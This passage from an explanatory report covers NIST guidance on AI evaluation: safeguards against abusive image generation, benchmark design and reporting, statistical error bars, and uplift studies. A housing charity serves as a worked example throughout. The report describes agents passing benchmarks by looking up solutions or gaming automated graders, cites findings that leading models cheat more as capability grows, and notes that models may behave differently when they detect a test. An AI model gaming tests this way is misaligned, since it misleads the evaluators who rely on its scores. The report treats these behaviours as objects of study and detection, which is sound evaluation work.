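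Most of the measures in AI 100-4 therefore aim to stop people from making or sharing the images:

| Measure | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Developers remove abusive images before training | Filters miss some, and a model may combine things it learned from lawful images |
| Filter prompts | Software blocks requests for such images | Users find wording that the filter does not recognise |
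| Filter outputs | Software checks each image before the user sees it | It makes mistakes on ambiguous images, and people who run their own models can remove it |
| Match hashes | Platforms compare uploads with fingerprints of known images | It cannot recognise a new image |
| Red-team the model | Testers check whether the safeguards hold | They may miss new methods, and the test itself may be illegal |

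A cryptographic hash changes completely if anyone alters the file, so a match means that two files are almost certainly identical. A perceptual hash stays similar after small changes such as compression, which catches more copies but sometimes matches unrelated images. Either kind is only as reliable as the decision to put the original image in the database. One sentence in AI 100-4 omits the word "not" and says that hashing "will prevent all harms" from these images, but the rest of the sentence makes the intended meaning clear.

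Intimate images are harder to classify because software cannot determine from an image whether the person shown consented. Platforms depend mainly on victims to identify the images, through services such as StopNCII.org, and NIST wants research on ways to relieve victims of that burden.

Producing child abuse material is generally a crime, even if the purpose is to test an AI safeguard, and American companies had no legal immunity for such tests in 2024. A developer can instead test a model's related abilities separately and infer whether it could produce the material, but researchers had not established at that time how reliable that inference is.

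## Designing and reporting a benchmark test

In NIST's GenAI pilot, a detector's score depended heavily on which generators the organisers included. A language model's score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, can similarly change with the wording of the prompt, the tools the model may use and the number of attempts it gets.

CAISI wrote *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2 ipd) to help organisations run benchmark tests properly and describe them clearly. It covers benchmarks on which software grades the answers. CAISI intended it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or independently test AI systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft came out on 30 January 2026, and the comment period closed on 31 March.

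NIST had apparently not published a later version of AI 800-2 by early December 2026, so the correct citation is still "NIST AI 800-2 ipd, January 2026". NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework is a method for building a custom assessment of any kind of AI system, not a new version of AI 800-2.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives and benchmarks | 1.1 Define the objectives; 1.2 select benchmarks that meet them |
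| 2. Running the test | 2.1 Design the protocol; 2.2 write the code; 2.3 run the test and track results; 2.4 debug it |
| 3. Analysis and reporting | 3.1 Analyse the results and their uncertainty; 3.2 share details and data; 3.3 make qualified claims |

### Stating the purpose

Evaluators first write down how they will use the results and what ability they want to measure. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that CAISI considers automated benchmarks most useful when tasks are structured, have answers that software can check and stay the same over time. These benchmarks work less well for tasks that are subjective, change over time or involve people. For instance, measuring how much a model helps people do a job requires an uplift study, which NIST covers in a separate draft.

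The purpose also determines which score matters. A firm that wants help with routine letters will care mostly about average performance, while someone assessing a serious risk may care more about the best or worst the model can do.

A mistake at this step leads to a conclusion broader than the questions support. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, give the example of claiming that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the benchmark measured only the model's accuracy on maths problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends measuring only the chosen ability. A maths test written in difficult English, for example, also measures reading ability.

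### Choosing or writing the questions

A public benchmark takes little work to set up, and other people's results are available for comparison. But it may not match the intended use, and it doesn't help in choosing between the best models if they all score about the same. An organisation can write its own questions instead, but this takes experts' time. Keller and colleagues note that there are few guidelines for building a reliable benchmark.

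In either case, evaluators should read some of the questions themselves and record whether the benchmark measures the ability directly or only something related to it. A larger and more varied set of questions supports broader conclusions.

The main danger with public questions is contamination, which means that the questions or answers were in the model's training data. A contaminated model may do much better on the published questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Evaluators can reduce the risk by keeping the questions or answers private, but outsiders then cannot check them. Publishing a representative sample is a reasonable compromise. CAISI's list of open research questions includes how to find out how much of a benchmark was in a model's training data.

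### Setting up the model

The protocol is the full set of procedures for a test. CAISI has four aims for it, which often conflict: to allow fair comparisons between models, resemble real use, control costs and, where the purpose requires it, get the best performance from the model.

| Setting | Choices | How an error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The same prompt for every model is simpler to compare; a prompt tuned to each model shows more of what it can do | Wrong answers come from misread instructions or the wrong format |
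| Internet access | Access may be more realistic; blocking it stops the model from looking up answers | The model visits pages that contain the solutions |
| Reasoning effort | Low effort is cheaper; high effort usually gives better answers | The model runs out of budget before it finishes |
| Safeguards | Leaving them on shows what the public gets; turning them off shows the underlying ability | The grader counts refusals as lack of ability |
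| Provider | The developer's own service is convenient; running the model independently gives more control | Scores fall well below the developer's published ones |

Evaluators also need to choose the number of attempts carefully. If a model has probability p of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time would therefore score 83 percent if evaluators gave it five attempts and counted any success. That score can fairly measure what a patient attacker who can recognise a success could achieve, but it would mislead a customer who will ask each question once.

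Evaluators who refine a prompt by trial and error should use separate questions for the final score. Otherwise they may fit the prompt to the quirks of the test and get a score that the model can't match on new questions.

### Grading the answers

A simple program can grade multiple-choice answers, numbers and computer code. It gives the same result every time but may reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. For longer, free-text answers, evaluators often use another language model as the judge, with a written marking guide. The judge may be biased, and it may grade the same answer differently if run again.

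Evaluators can find these errors by comparing the judge's grades with human grades on a representative sample. They can also use several judges and check where their grades differ. The judge should be the same for every model in a comparison, or differences in marking may look like differences in ability.

### Running and debugging

Evaluators should first run a few questions, read the output and fix any faults before paying for the full run. They should save every input, output and tool action, along with the model version, provider, code version and all settings. An average score can hide a fault that is obvious in these transcripts, such as a tool that never worked.

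CAISI had been running a popular coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that staff discovered the difference by reading other evaluators' transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify which setting to use.

### Right answers by illegitimate means

An agent can pass a test without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. NIST calls this evaluation cheating and divides it into two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer during the test, for example online. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring, for example by writing a program that passes the checks without fixing the fault. CAISI distinguishes solution contamination from contaminated training data because an agent can look up an answer published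 after its training ended.

CAISI's definition does not require the agent to have broken a stated rule or understood what the evaluators wanted. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent is what matters, because an unintended solution makes the score a poor guide to performance elsewhere and makes comparisons unfair to models that keep to the intended task.

CAISI searched its old transcripts and reported in late 2025 that successful cheating was rare on most of its benchmarks. It affected well under 1 percent of runs on two well-known sets of coding and hacking tasks, but 4.8 percent on an internal set. These figures are lower bounds, since the search may have missed some cases, and they come from now-outdated models. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were much more common. Other researchers built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated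 on most of them. More capable models generally cheated more.

#### How transcript review works

Nobody at CAISI could have read every transcript, so the staff used other models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes the procedure:

1. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a marking guide with examples of what does and does not count as cheating.
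2. It flags suspicious steps, gives a reason and rates its confidence from 1 to 10.
3. The software averages the reviewers' ratings and keeps cases with an average of at least 5.
4. People check the cases in which cheating appears to have produced a correct answer.

Staff began with review tools that flagged too many cases, because people can discard false alarms but never see the cases the tools miss. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a later paper with the UK AI Security Institute and others on building and validating such tools.

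#### What review does to the score

An agent's score falls when reviewers find false successes. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 runs and reviewers find that it cheated in 5 of the 60. Its score is 55 percent if the evaluators count those runs as failures, but 57.9 percent (55 of 95) if they discard them. CAISI considers discarding them acceptable when cheating is rare and suggests automatically counting them as failures when it is common. Evaluators should report which method they used. A score can also rise if reviewers find that a broken tool caused some of the failures and the evaluators fix it and rerun the test.

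Correcting scores by a few points can change which of two similar models ranks first, and corrections can be larger. When the testing company Scale AI blocked access to a website that hosted many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15 percent.

It is better to prevent problems in a test than to correct them afterward, but strict rules can also distort the test. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, while its cybersecurity tests allow software installation and access to a list of approved websites. It also rewrote its instructions, which had left out some rules and banned some research that human experts would normally do.

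### Analysing and reporting

CAISI advises evaluators to give a confidence interval or standard error with each score, and NIST's AI 800-3 presents statistical models for calculating this uncertainty. CAISI also suggests publishing results for individual questions. It treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. If confidentiality prevents this, evaluators can still disclose their settings and how they checked for cheating.

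The final practice is to qualify claims. Suppose a housing charity wants an AI assistant to draft answers to tenants' questions about deposits, repairs and eviction. Its caseworkers write 200 questions and use them to test a fictional model, Harrow-2. The table compares a complete report entry with an inadequate one.

| Item | Complete entry | Inadequate entry |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide whether caseworkers should use the assistant for first drafts | "To see how good the model is" |
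| Ability measured | Answering single questions on our state's rental law correctly | "Legal reasoning" |
| Questions | 200, based on unpublished cases from 2024 and 2025; two caseworkers agreed on each answer | "200 questions" |
| Model | Harrow-2, version of 14 September 2026, from the developer's own service; safeguards on | "Harrow" |
| Prompt and tools | Prompt in appendix, tuned on 50 other questions; can search our legal guide; no internet | "Standard prompt" |
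| Budget | Five attempts per question, each scored separately; medium reasoning effort; limit of 8,000 tokens per answer | Not stated |
| Grading | A second model used our marking guide; caseworkers graded 100 of the answers and agreed with it on 95 | "Graded by AI" |
| Transcript review | AI reviewers read all 1,000 transcripts; staff confirmed that 12 correct answers came from an answer file left in the search folder, and counted them as wrong | None |
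| Result | 82.4 percent correct (95 percent confidence interval: 77.9 to 86.9); 142 questions right every time, 18 wrong every time, 40 mixed | "84 percent accurate" |
| Claim | Useful for first drafts that a caseworker checks; not tested on conversations, other states' law or differences between groups of tenants | "Ready to advise tenants" |

The 84 percent in the inadequate entry is the rounded score from before the review, so it includes the 12 copied answers. A reader also can't tell how the charity counted attempts. The same corrected results would give 91 percent if one correct answer in five attempts were enough, and 71 percent if all five had to be correct. The 71 percent is more useful to a tenant who might lose a home because of a wrong answer.

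The complete entry has weaknesses too. The charity should remove the leftover file and rerun the test, because the model might have answered some of those 12 correctly without the file. The judge's five disagreements with the caseworkers could also have made the score too high or too low.

### The Princeton comment on reliability

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that CAISI concentrates too much on accuracy. The researchers had tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Agents often got different results on the same task, failed when someone reworded the instructions and could not tell which tasks they would get wrong. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly.

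The researchers want CAISI to make reliability a separate objective with four parts:

- Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way each time.
- Robustness is whether it copes with changed wording, data or technical faults.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how much harm its failures cause.

CAISI's draft already covers some of this. It mentions robustness in the introduction and glossary, discusses sensitivity to prompts, lists worst-case behaviour as a possible objective and recommends considering results for individual questions. On these points, the researchers mostly want CAISI to give existing advice more weight. Their new requests are for evaluators to ask agents how confident they are and report how severe the failures were.

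The researchers are also right that repeated runs deserve more emphasis. CAISI treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but repetition also shows whether an agent fails consistently or intermittently. If Harrow-2 always failed the same 35 questions, the charity could send those topics straight to a caseworker, but it cannot do that for the 40 questions on which the model's answers vary. But five runs cost about five times as much as one, so a recommendation to repeat the test would suit a small organisation better than the fixed requirement they propose.

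Their work also supports CAISI's advice on debugging. Errors in the answer key of a customer service benchmark led graders to mark some correct answers as wrong, which made agents look overconfident. Almost all the agents' predictability scores improved once the researchers used a corrected set of tasks.

### The civil-society comments

The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), whose 18 signatories include the Center for Democracy and Technology, objects that the draft does not give enough guidance on testing for discrimination. The signatories want evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and employment to check whether a model treats otherwise identical people differently, and whether its results disadvantage a legally protected group.

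CAISI could add at least the first check to the draft without widening its scope. The charity could repeat its 200 questions, changing only the tenant's name or family situation, and use software to compare the answers. CAISI says many of its practices also apply to behaviour other than capability, so an evaluator can already choose this objective. However, little in the draft would prompt an evaluator who had not thought of it.

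The groups' requests for field tests and monitoring after release fit the draft less well, because it covers only automated benchmarks. CAISI acknowledges that such benchmarks cannot serve every purpose and expects to write guidelines on other kinds of evaluation. The groups also want NIST to "require" several practices, which it cannot do in a voluntary guideline. Even a recommendation on discrimination may be unlikely, since the Commerce Department left civil rights testing out of CAISI's duties in 2025.

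NFHA's experience is useful whatever NIST decides. When NFHA tested how models recommend homes to buyers, staff who read the raw data found invented information and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also warns that a provider may withdraw the model used as a judge, so evaluators need a plan for replacing it.

The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks CAISI to consider readers without technical training, because insurers and certifiers increasingly rely on test results. The qualified claim is probably the part of a report that would help these readers most, so it should be in plain language.

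### The international network's practices

In July 2026, the international network of government testing bodies completed its first guide to evaluation. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* builds openly on CAISI's draft AI 800-2 and follows the order of its first two stages. The network wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results, which the draft covers in its third stage, and refers readers to the draft and other sources for more on agents. Anyone writing a test report therefore still needs the draft.

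The network gives more detailed advice on getting a model's best performance, and suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: 2 to 5 questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompt, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they work poorly for a small test. The charity would have only 40 to 60 of its 200 questions left for the final score, which would make the result much less certain. It would do better to spend its time writing 50 extra questions for tuning.

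To keep results comparable, the network says that grading should be the same for every model, but prompts may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. The network also warns that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Evaluators should report any sign in the transcripts that a model has recognised a test, although it can do so without mentioning it.

### CAISI's open questions

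CAISI has published a list of measurement problems it considers unsolved, several of which limit what even a careful benchmark report can establish. Keller and colleagues ask how well results in one field carry over to another, how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and when one AI system should grade another. The charity can answer the last question only for its own test, by checking a sample by hand.

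Many reports give no human baseline, so readers cannot tell whether a score is good. The charity's 82.4 percent would look better if new caseworkers averaged 70 percent than if they averaged 95 percent. Researchers also need better ways to combine results from benchmarks that rank the same models differently.

Keller and colleagues' last group of questions is about measuring AI in use, including how to involve the people it affects and how to tell whether it caused a change in their lives. For the charity, that would mean checking whether tenants who got help from the assistant kept their homes more often.

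## Calculating what a benchmark score means

The housing charity's assistant scored 82.4 percent on the charity's own 200 questions. The 95 percent confidence interval for its score on tenants' questions in general is 77.9 to 86.9. The charity could also have calculated a narrower interval, about 81.0 to 83.8, from the same answers. That interval is also correct, but it applies only to those 200 questions.

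*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines these two measures and compares ways of calculating them. The final version of the report, NIST AI 800-3, came out in February 2026.

### Two kinds of accuracy

Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the kind the benchmark samples. The average score is a reasonable estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty is that the model may answer the same question differently each time. Generalized accuracy has this uncertainty too, but it also depends on which questions were sampled, since another set of the same kind might have been easier.

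A developer checking that an update hasn't broken a fixed list of tasks needs benchmark accuracy. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving test with published questions. Most evaluators want to measure the underlying ability, so they need generalized accuracy. The charity does too, because tenants will ask new questions.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and a model attempts each one five times. The model has a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50 percent chance on the other half, so its average chance is 70 percent.

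Variance measures how far results spread around their average. An answer that is right with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the easier questions and 0.25 for the harder ones. The average of these, 0.17, is the within-question variance. The two probabilities, 0.9 and 0.5, each differ from their average of 0.7 by 0.2, so the between-question variance is 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 0.04.

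The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true value. With N questions and R attempts at each, the two standard errors are:

- benchmark accuracy: √(within ÷ NR) = √(0.17 ÷ 500) = 1.8 points
- generalized accuracy: √(between ÷ N + within ÷ NR) = √(0.04 ÷ 100 + 0.17 ÷ 500) = 2.7 points.

Miller (2024) derives the second formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population. The 95 percent intervals, which extend 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, are 66.4 to 73.6 for this benchmark and 64.7 to 75.3 for questions of this kind.

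A common shortcut is to treat all 500 answers as independent, which gives a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500), or 2.0 points. This is too large for benchmark accuracy and too small for generalized accuracy. It would be correct for generalized accuracy if the model had answered 500 different questions once each, but five answers to one question provide less information about other questions than single answers to five questions do.

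| Attempts per question | Error for these 100 questions | Error for questions of this kind | Error if all answers were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.0 | 0 |

More attempts per question reduce only the within-question part of the error. The between-question part stays at √(0.04 ÷ 100), so the error of the average cannot fall below 2.0 points with 100 questions of this kind. Halving that minimum to 1.0 point would take 400 questions. The shortcut also becomes more misleading as attempts increase, because it treats repeated attempts at the same questions as evidence about new ones.

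### Estimating the errors from real answers

Evaluators don't know a model's true chance of answering each question correctly, so they have to estimate the variances. For generalized accuracy, they can average the scores from all attempts at each question, find the standard deviation of those averages and divide it by √N. The result includes both parts of the error.

For benchmark accuracy, the method estimates the within-question variance as s(1 − s) × R ÷ (R − 1), where s is the share of attempts the model gets right on a question and R is the number of attempts. A question that the model gets right four times out of five contributes 0.8 × 0.2 × 5 ÷ 4, or 0.20. The standard error is the square root of the average variance across questions divided by the total number of answers. The method needs at least two attempts per question, because a single wrong answer could come from a hard question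 or from bad luck.

The shortcut can cause larger errors on real data than in the example. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs under each of two prompts. Treating the runs as independent made the intervals about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

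Repeated runs helped little, because the models got the same result on all five runs for about 80 percent of the problems. Even unlimited runs would have narrowed the interval by only 14 percent for the median model and 23 percent at most. In the invented example, unlimited attempts cut the error by more than half because that model is much less consistent. Zhou and colleagues used a setting that makes models' answers less random than in many coding tests, so repetition may help more in other tests.

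They recommend a pilot with two or three runs to measure both variances, and then spending the remaining budget on new problems. If new questions are expensive, the best number of attempts is

√[(within ÷ between) × (cost of a question ÷ cost of an answer)].

In the invented example, five attempts would be about right if writing a question cost six times as much as getting an answer. If it cost 100 times as much, about 21 attempts would be best.

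### Comparing two models

Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Suppose a rival to the model in the example has a 96 percent chance of answering correctly on half of the 100 questions and a 56 percent chance on the rest, for an average of 76 percent. Its lead on these questions is 6 points, with a standard error of 2.5 and a 95 percent interval of 1.1 to 10.9, which excludes zero.

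For other questions of this kind, the answer depends on whether both models find the same questions hard. If they do, the rival is 6 points better on every question and the error is still 2.5. If only 35 of the first model's 50 easier questions are also among the rival's easier ones, the error rises to 3.3 and the interval becomes −0.5 to 12.5, so the rival might be no better on a new set. An evaluator who ignored that both models answered the same questions would get an even larger error, 3.8.

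Repeated attempts at each question often help more when comparing two models than when scoring one. Wang measured more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, when both models answered the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually affected the comparison more than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, matching the answers by question and averaging repeated attempts cut the smallest detectable difference between typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. This is compatible with the 23 percent limit that Zhou and colleagues found, because that limit applies to a single model's score.

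### The generalized linear mixed model

The methods so far need only averages and variances. Keller and colleagues compare them with a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In its basic form,

ln[p<sub>mi</sub> ÷ (1 − p<sub>mi</sub>)] = a<sub>m</sub> + q<sub>i</sub>, where q<sub>i</sub> follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ<sup>2</sup>.

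| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p<sub>mi</sub> | The chance that AI model m answers question i correctly on one attempt |
| ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] | The log-odds, which turn a chance between 0 and 1 into a number of any size; 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes 2.2 |
| a<sub>m</sub> | The AI model's capability, as its log-odds on a question of average difficulty |
| q<sub>i</sub> | How easy the question is; a negative value means it is harder than average |
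| σ<sup>2</sup> | How much questions of this kind vary in difficulty |

Statisticians call a<sub>m</sub> a fixed effect because the evaluator cares about these particular AI models, and q<sub>i</sub> a random effect because the questions represent a larger population. The statistical model is "mixed" because it contains both.

Converting capability back into accuracy requires averaging p over the whole range of questions, and this average is the generalized accuracy. In the invented example, the log-odds are 2.2 for the easier questions and 0 for the harder ones. Their midpoint, 1.1, corresponds to 75 percent, but the model's accuracy is 70 percent. An evaluator who reported accuracy on an average question would therefore overstate the model's accuracy by 5 points.

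The basic model rests on several assumptions:

- The questions are independent draws from one population, and their difficulties follow a normal distribution.
- Once capability and difficulty are fixed, one answer does not affect another.
- Capability and difficulty simply add up, so a question that is hard for one AI model is equally hard for the others.

The third assumption is often doubtful. It fails in the example because the rival often gets some questions wrong that the first model usually gets right. Evaluators can add terms to allow for this. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses a related formula in which some questions separate strong models from weak ones better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) covers 54 models and 13 scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent), and includes terms for how well each model works with each scaffold on a particular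 benchmark.

According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, GLMMs are well established in other fields but uncommon in AI evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute had already released software for a similar approach, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025).

### NIST's tests of the method

Keller and colleagues first tried the GLMM on simulated results, where they set the true accuracy and could check whether a method recovered it. They then applied the GLMM to results from 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages).

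On both simulated and real data, a GLMM that suited the data gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to the plain averages, with less uncertainty. On GPQA-Diamond, a simple average gave the widest intervals for generalized accuracy, averages over repeated attempts gave narrower ones, and the GLMM gave the narrowest. Repeated attempts narrowed the intervals by supplying more answers. The further narrowing from the GLMM depends on additional assumptions and is only as reliable as they are.

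The GLMM also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry was particularly hard for the 22 models on GPQA-Diamond. The question writers' difficulty labels were poor predictors of difficulty for the models, since the median difficulty was nearly the same for "expert" questions as for "undergrad - hard" ones. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Difficulty estimates can also help find faulty questions, because if strong models keep failing a question that looks easy, its answer key may be wrong.

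The third benefit is separating the variance within each question from the variance between questions. The models averaged about 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about simple tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). They were more consistent on each question in Penguins than in Formal Fallacies, but their performance varied more from question to question.

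As with the charity's assistant, users can work around consistent failures more easily than intermittent ones. The difference also affects test budgets. Extra attempts at each question reduce the error more on a task like Formal Fallacies, while a task like Penguins needs more questions.

### When the method misleads

NIST's results hold only when the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) fits the data, though some errors in the model do little harm. *Geometric ergodicity of the block Gibbs sampler for Bayesian linear mixed models* (2026) reports simulations in which the model assumed normally distributed effects, but extreme effects were more common than a normal distribution predicts. The estimates stayed nearly unbiased and the intervals remained valid, but they were up to 11 percent wider than necessary.

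That result is less reassuring for benchmarks because it concerns continuous measurements. With right-or-wrong answers, generalized accuracy depends on the whole distribution of difficulty, so assuming the wrong shape can shift the estimate. The invented benchmark would fit the bell-curve assumption poorly because its questions fall into two groups. A sensible check is to compare the GLMM's estimate with the plain average and investigate any large gap. Luettgau and colleagues also recommend fitting several models and comparing how well they predict new data.

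**Few benchmarks are random samples.** Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website and describe generalizing from these as an idealization. If tenants' questions next year differ from the charity's old cases, for example because the law changes, none of these formulas will correct the score or widen the interval enough.

An overall score also depends on the mix of questions. Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, and estimated its accuracy at 47 percent on coding and 84 percent on reasoning. Counting every question equally gives about 78 percent overall, which is close to the reasoning score mainly because there were more reasoning questions. Their statistical model put overall performance midway between the two subjects, which they considered the intuitive answer. Neither figure suits every user, because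 someone who mostly writes code should expect accuracy closer to 47 percent.

The standard error can also be too small if it is calculated as if related questions were independent. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large.

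Even a perfect random sample of questions covers only one source of uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that the effect of a fixed choice, such as the scoring method, does not shrink as evaluators add questions. To measure that effect, they have to repeat the test with a different choice.

The usual 95 percent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, works well only when a test has many questions. In simulations reported in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), such intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 percent of the time for tests with 100 questions. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, however short the test. For a small set of unrelated questions, each attempted once, Bowyer and colleagues recommend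 the Wilson interval, which common statistical software includes, or a simple Bayesian interval.

Small tests with related questions or repeated attempts are harder to analyze. Luettgau and colleagues say their kind of model gives stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, because it shares information between groups. But estimating how much the groups differ still requires enough groups. *Asymptotic Theory for Restricted Maximum Likelihood Estimators in Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2026) includes simulations of count data with only ten groups. Intervals for the overall level contained the true value about 87 percent of the time, and making the groups larger hardly helped.

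Bowyer and colleagues found that a Bayesian model for grouped questions had the right coverage even on small tests. However, they generated the test data from the same model, so the model might not fit real questions as well.

The number of AI models tested also matters, because their answers are used to estimate each question's difficulty. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) warns that methods from human testing may be unreliable when a benchmark has many questions but few models, or when the models have similar abilities. The MMLU analysis used 1,000 models, and difficulty estimates from two separate groups of 500 agreed almost perfectly. NIST had 22 models, so its difficulty estimates for individual questions are better for choosing which questions to inspect than for ranking them.

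## Testing with people and monitoring after release

The housing charity's benchmark measures how often its AI assistant answers tenants' questions correctly, but not whether tenants will get better advice, which also depends on how caseworkers edit the assistant's drafts. Caseworkers might catch its mistakes, or trust it and pass on errors they wouldn't have made themselves. To find out whether advice improves, the charity has to test the assistant with people or watch what happens once staff start using it.

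NIST has published a draft on measuring uplift, a report on pilot field tests, and a report on monitoring. Only the draft offers practices to follow.

### Uplift studies

Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. The centre's draft on measuring it, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801 ipd), came out on 24 November 2026. NIST is taking comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027, compared with 60 days for AI 800-2, its draft on benchmarks.

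The usual way to test how an AI system affects people's performance on a task is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign some participants to use the system and the rest to work without it, and compare the two groups. Assignment is random because people who choose to use AI may already be better or worse at the task than those who don't. Paskov, Wei and colleagues report in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) that such studies increasingly inform decisions about AI.

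The participants should resemble the people the decision is about. The charity would learn little from a test with law professors, and someone worried about amateurs making weapons would learn little from a test with trained chemists.

The tasks should resemble the real work but produce something graders can judge. When the real task is dangerous or illegal, researchers have to use a harmless substitute, and the results are useful only to the extent that the substitute resembles the real task.

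The control group should have whatever people would use without the AI system, which usually includes books and the internet. A control group with nothing would make the system look more useful than it is. For dangerous tasks, this comparison helps estimate what AI 800-1, the draft guideline on misuse, calls marginal risk. The comparison is getting harder to arrange because many search engines now put AI-written answers above their results.

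Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any results. If they measure speed, accuracy, confidence and satisfaction and then report whichever improved most, they will often find an uplift that is due to chance.

### A small uplift study

Suppose the charity recruits 80 trainee caseworkers and randomly assigns 40 to use the assistant. Everyone has an hour to advise a fictional tenant facing eviction, and can use the charity's legal guide and ordinary websites. Two senior caseworkers, who don't know which group each answer came from, decide whether the advice is correct.

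With the assistant, 28 of the 40 trainees (70 percent) give correct advice. Without it, 20 of 40 (50 percent) do. The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points, and its standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40 + 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 40) = 10.7 points.

The 95 percent confidence interval therefore runs from −1 to 41 points. The assistant may be a great help or no help at all, and the charity can't yet tell which. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true uplift of this size, each group would need about

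7.85 × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 90 people.

Detecting a rise from 50 to 60 percent would take about 385 trainees in each group. Giving each trainee ten cases instead of one would help, but not as much as recruiting ten times as many trainees, because one person's answers tend to be similar in quality. The charity could also have every trainee do some cases with the assistant and some without, in random order. This would remove much of the variation between people from the comparison, but what trainees learn from the assistant may carry over to the cases they do alone.

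Small studies are especially weak evidence of safety. Suppose none of 20 volunteers manages a dangerous task with a model's help. That result would still occur about one time in 20 if the true success rate were 14 percent.

#### What can go wrong

Several common problems can change the result even when the arithmetic is right. The table assumes that the assistant raises the success rate from 50 to 70 percent.

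| Problem | Effect on the charity's result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the control group secretly uses a similar chatbot | The control group scores 55 percent, and uplift falls to 15 points | Supervise the session or record what is on the screens |
| A quarter of the other group ignores the assistant | That group scores 65 percent, and uplift falls to 15 points | Record how much each person used it |
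| Ten people in the control group who would have failed give up, and the charity leaves them out | The control group scores 20 out of 30, and uplift falls to 3 points | Count everyone in the group they started in |
| Graders know who used the assistant | The result may shift either way | Hide the groups from the graders |

Whether the second problem is an error depends on the question. If the charity wants to know what will happen when it gives the assistant to its staff, 15 points is the right answer, because some staff will ignore it too. But 15 points would underestimate what a determined user could achieve.

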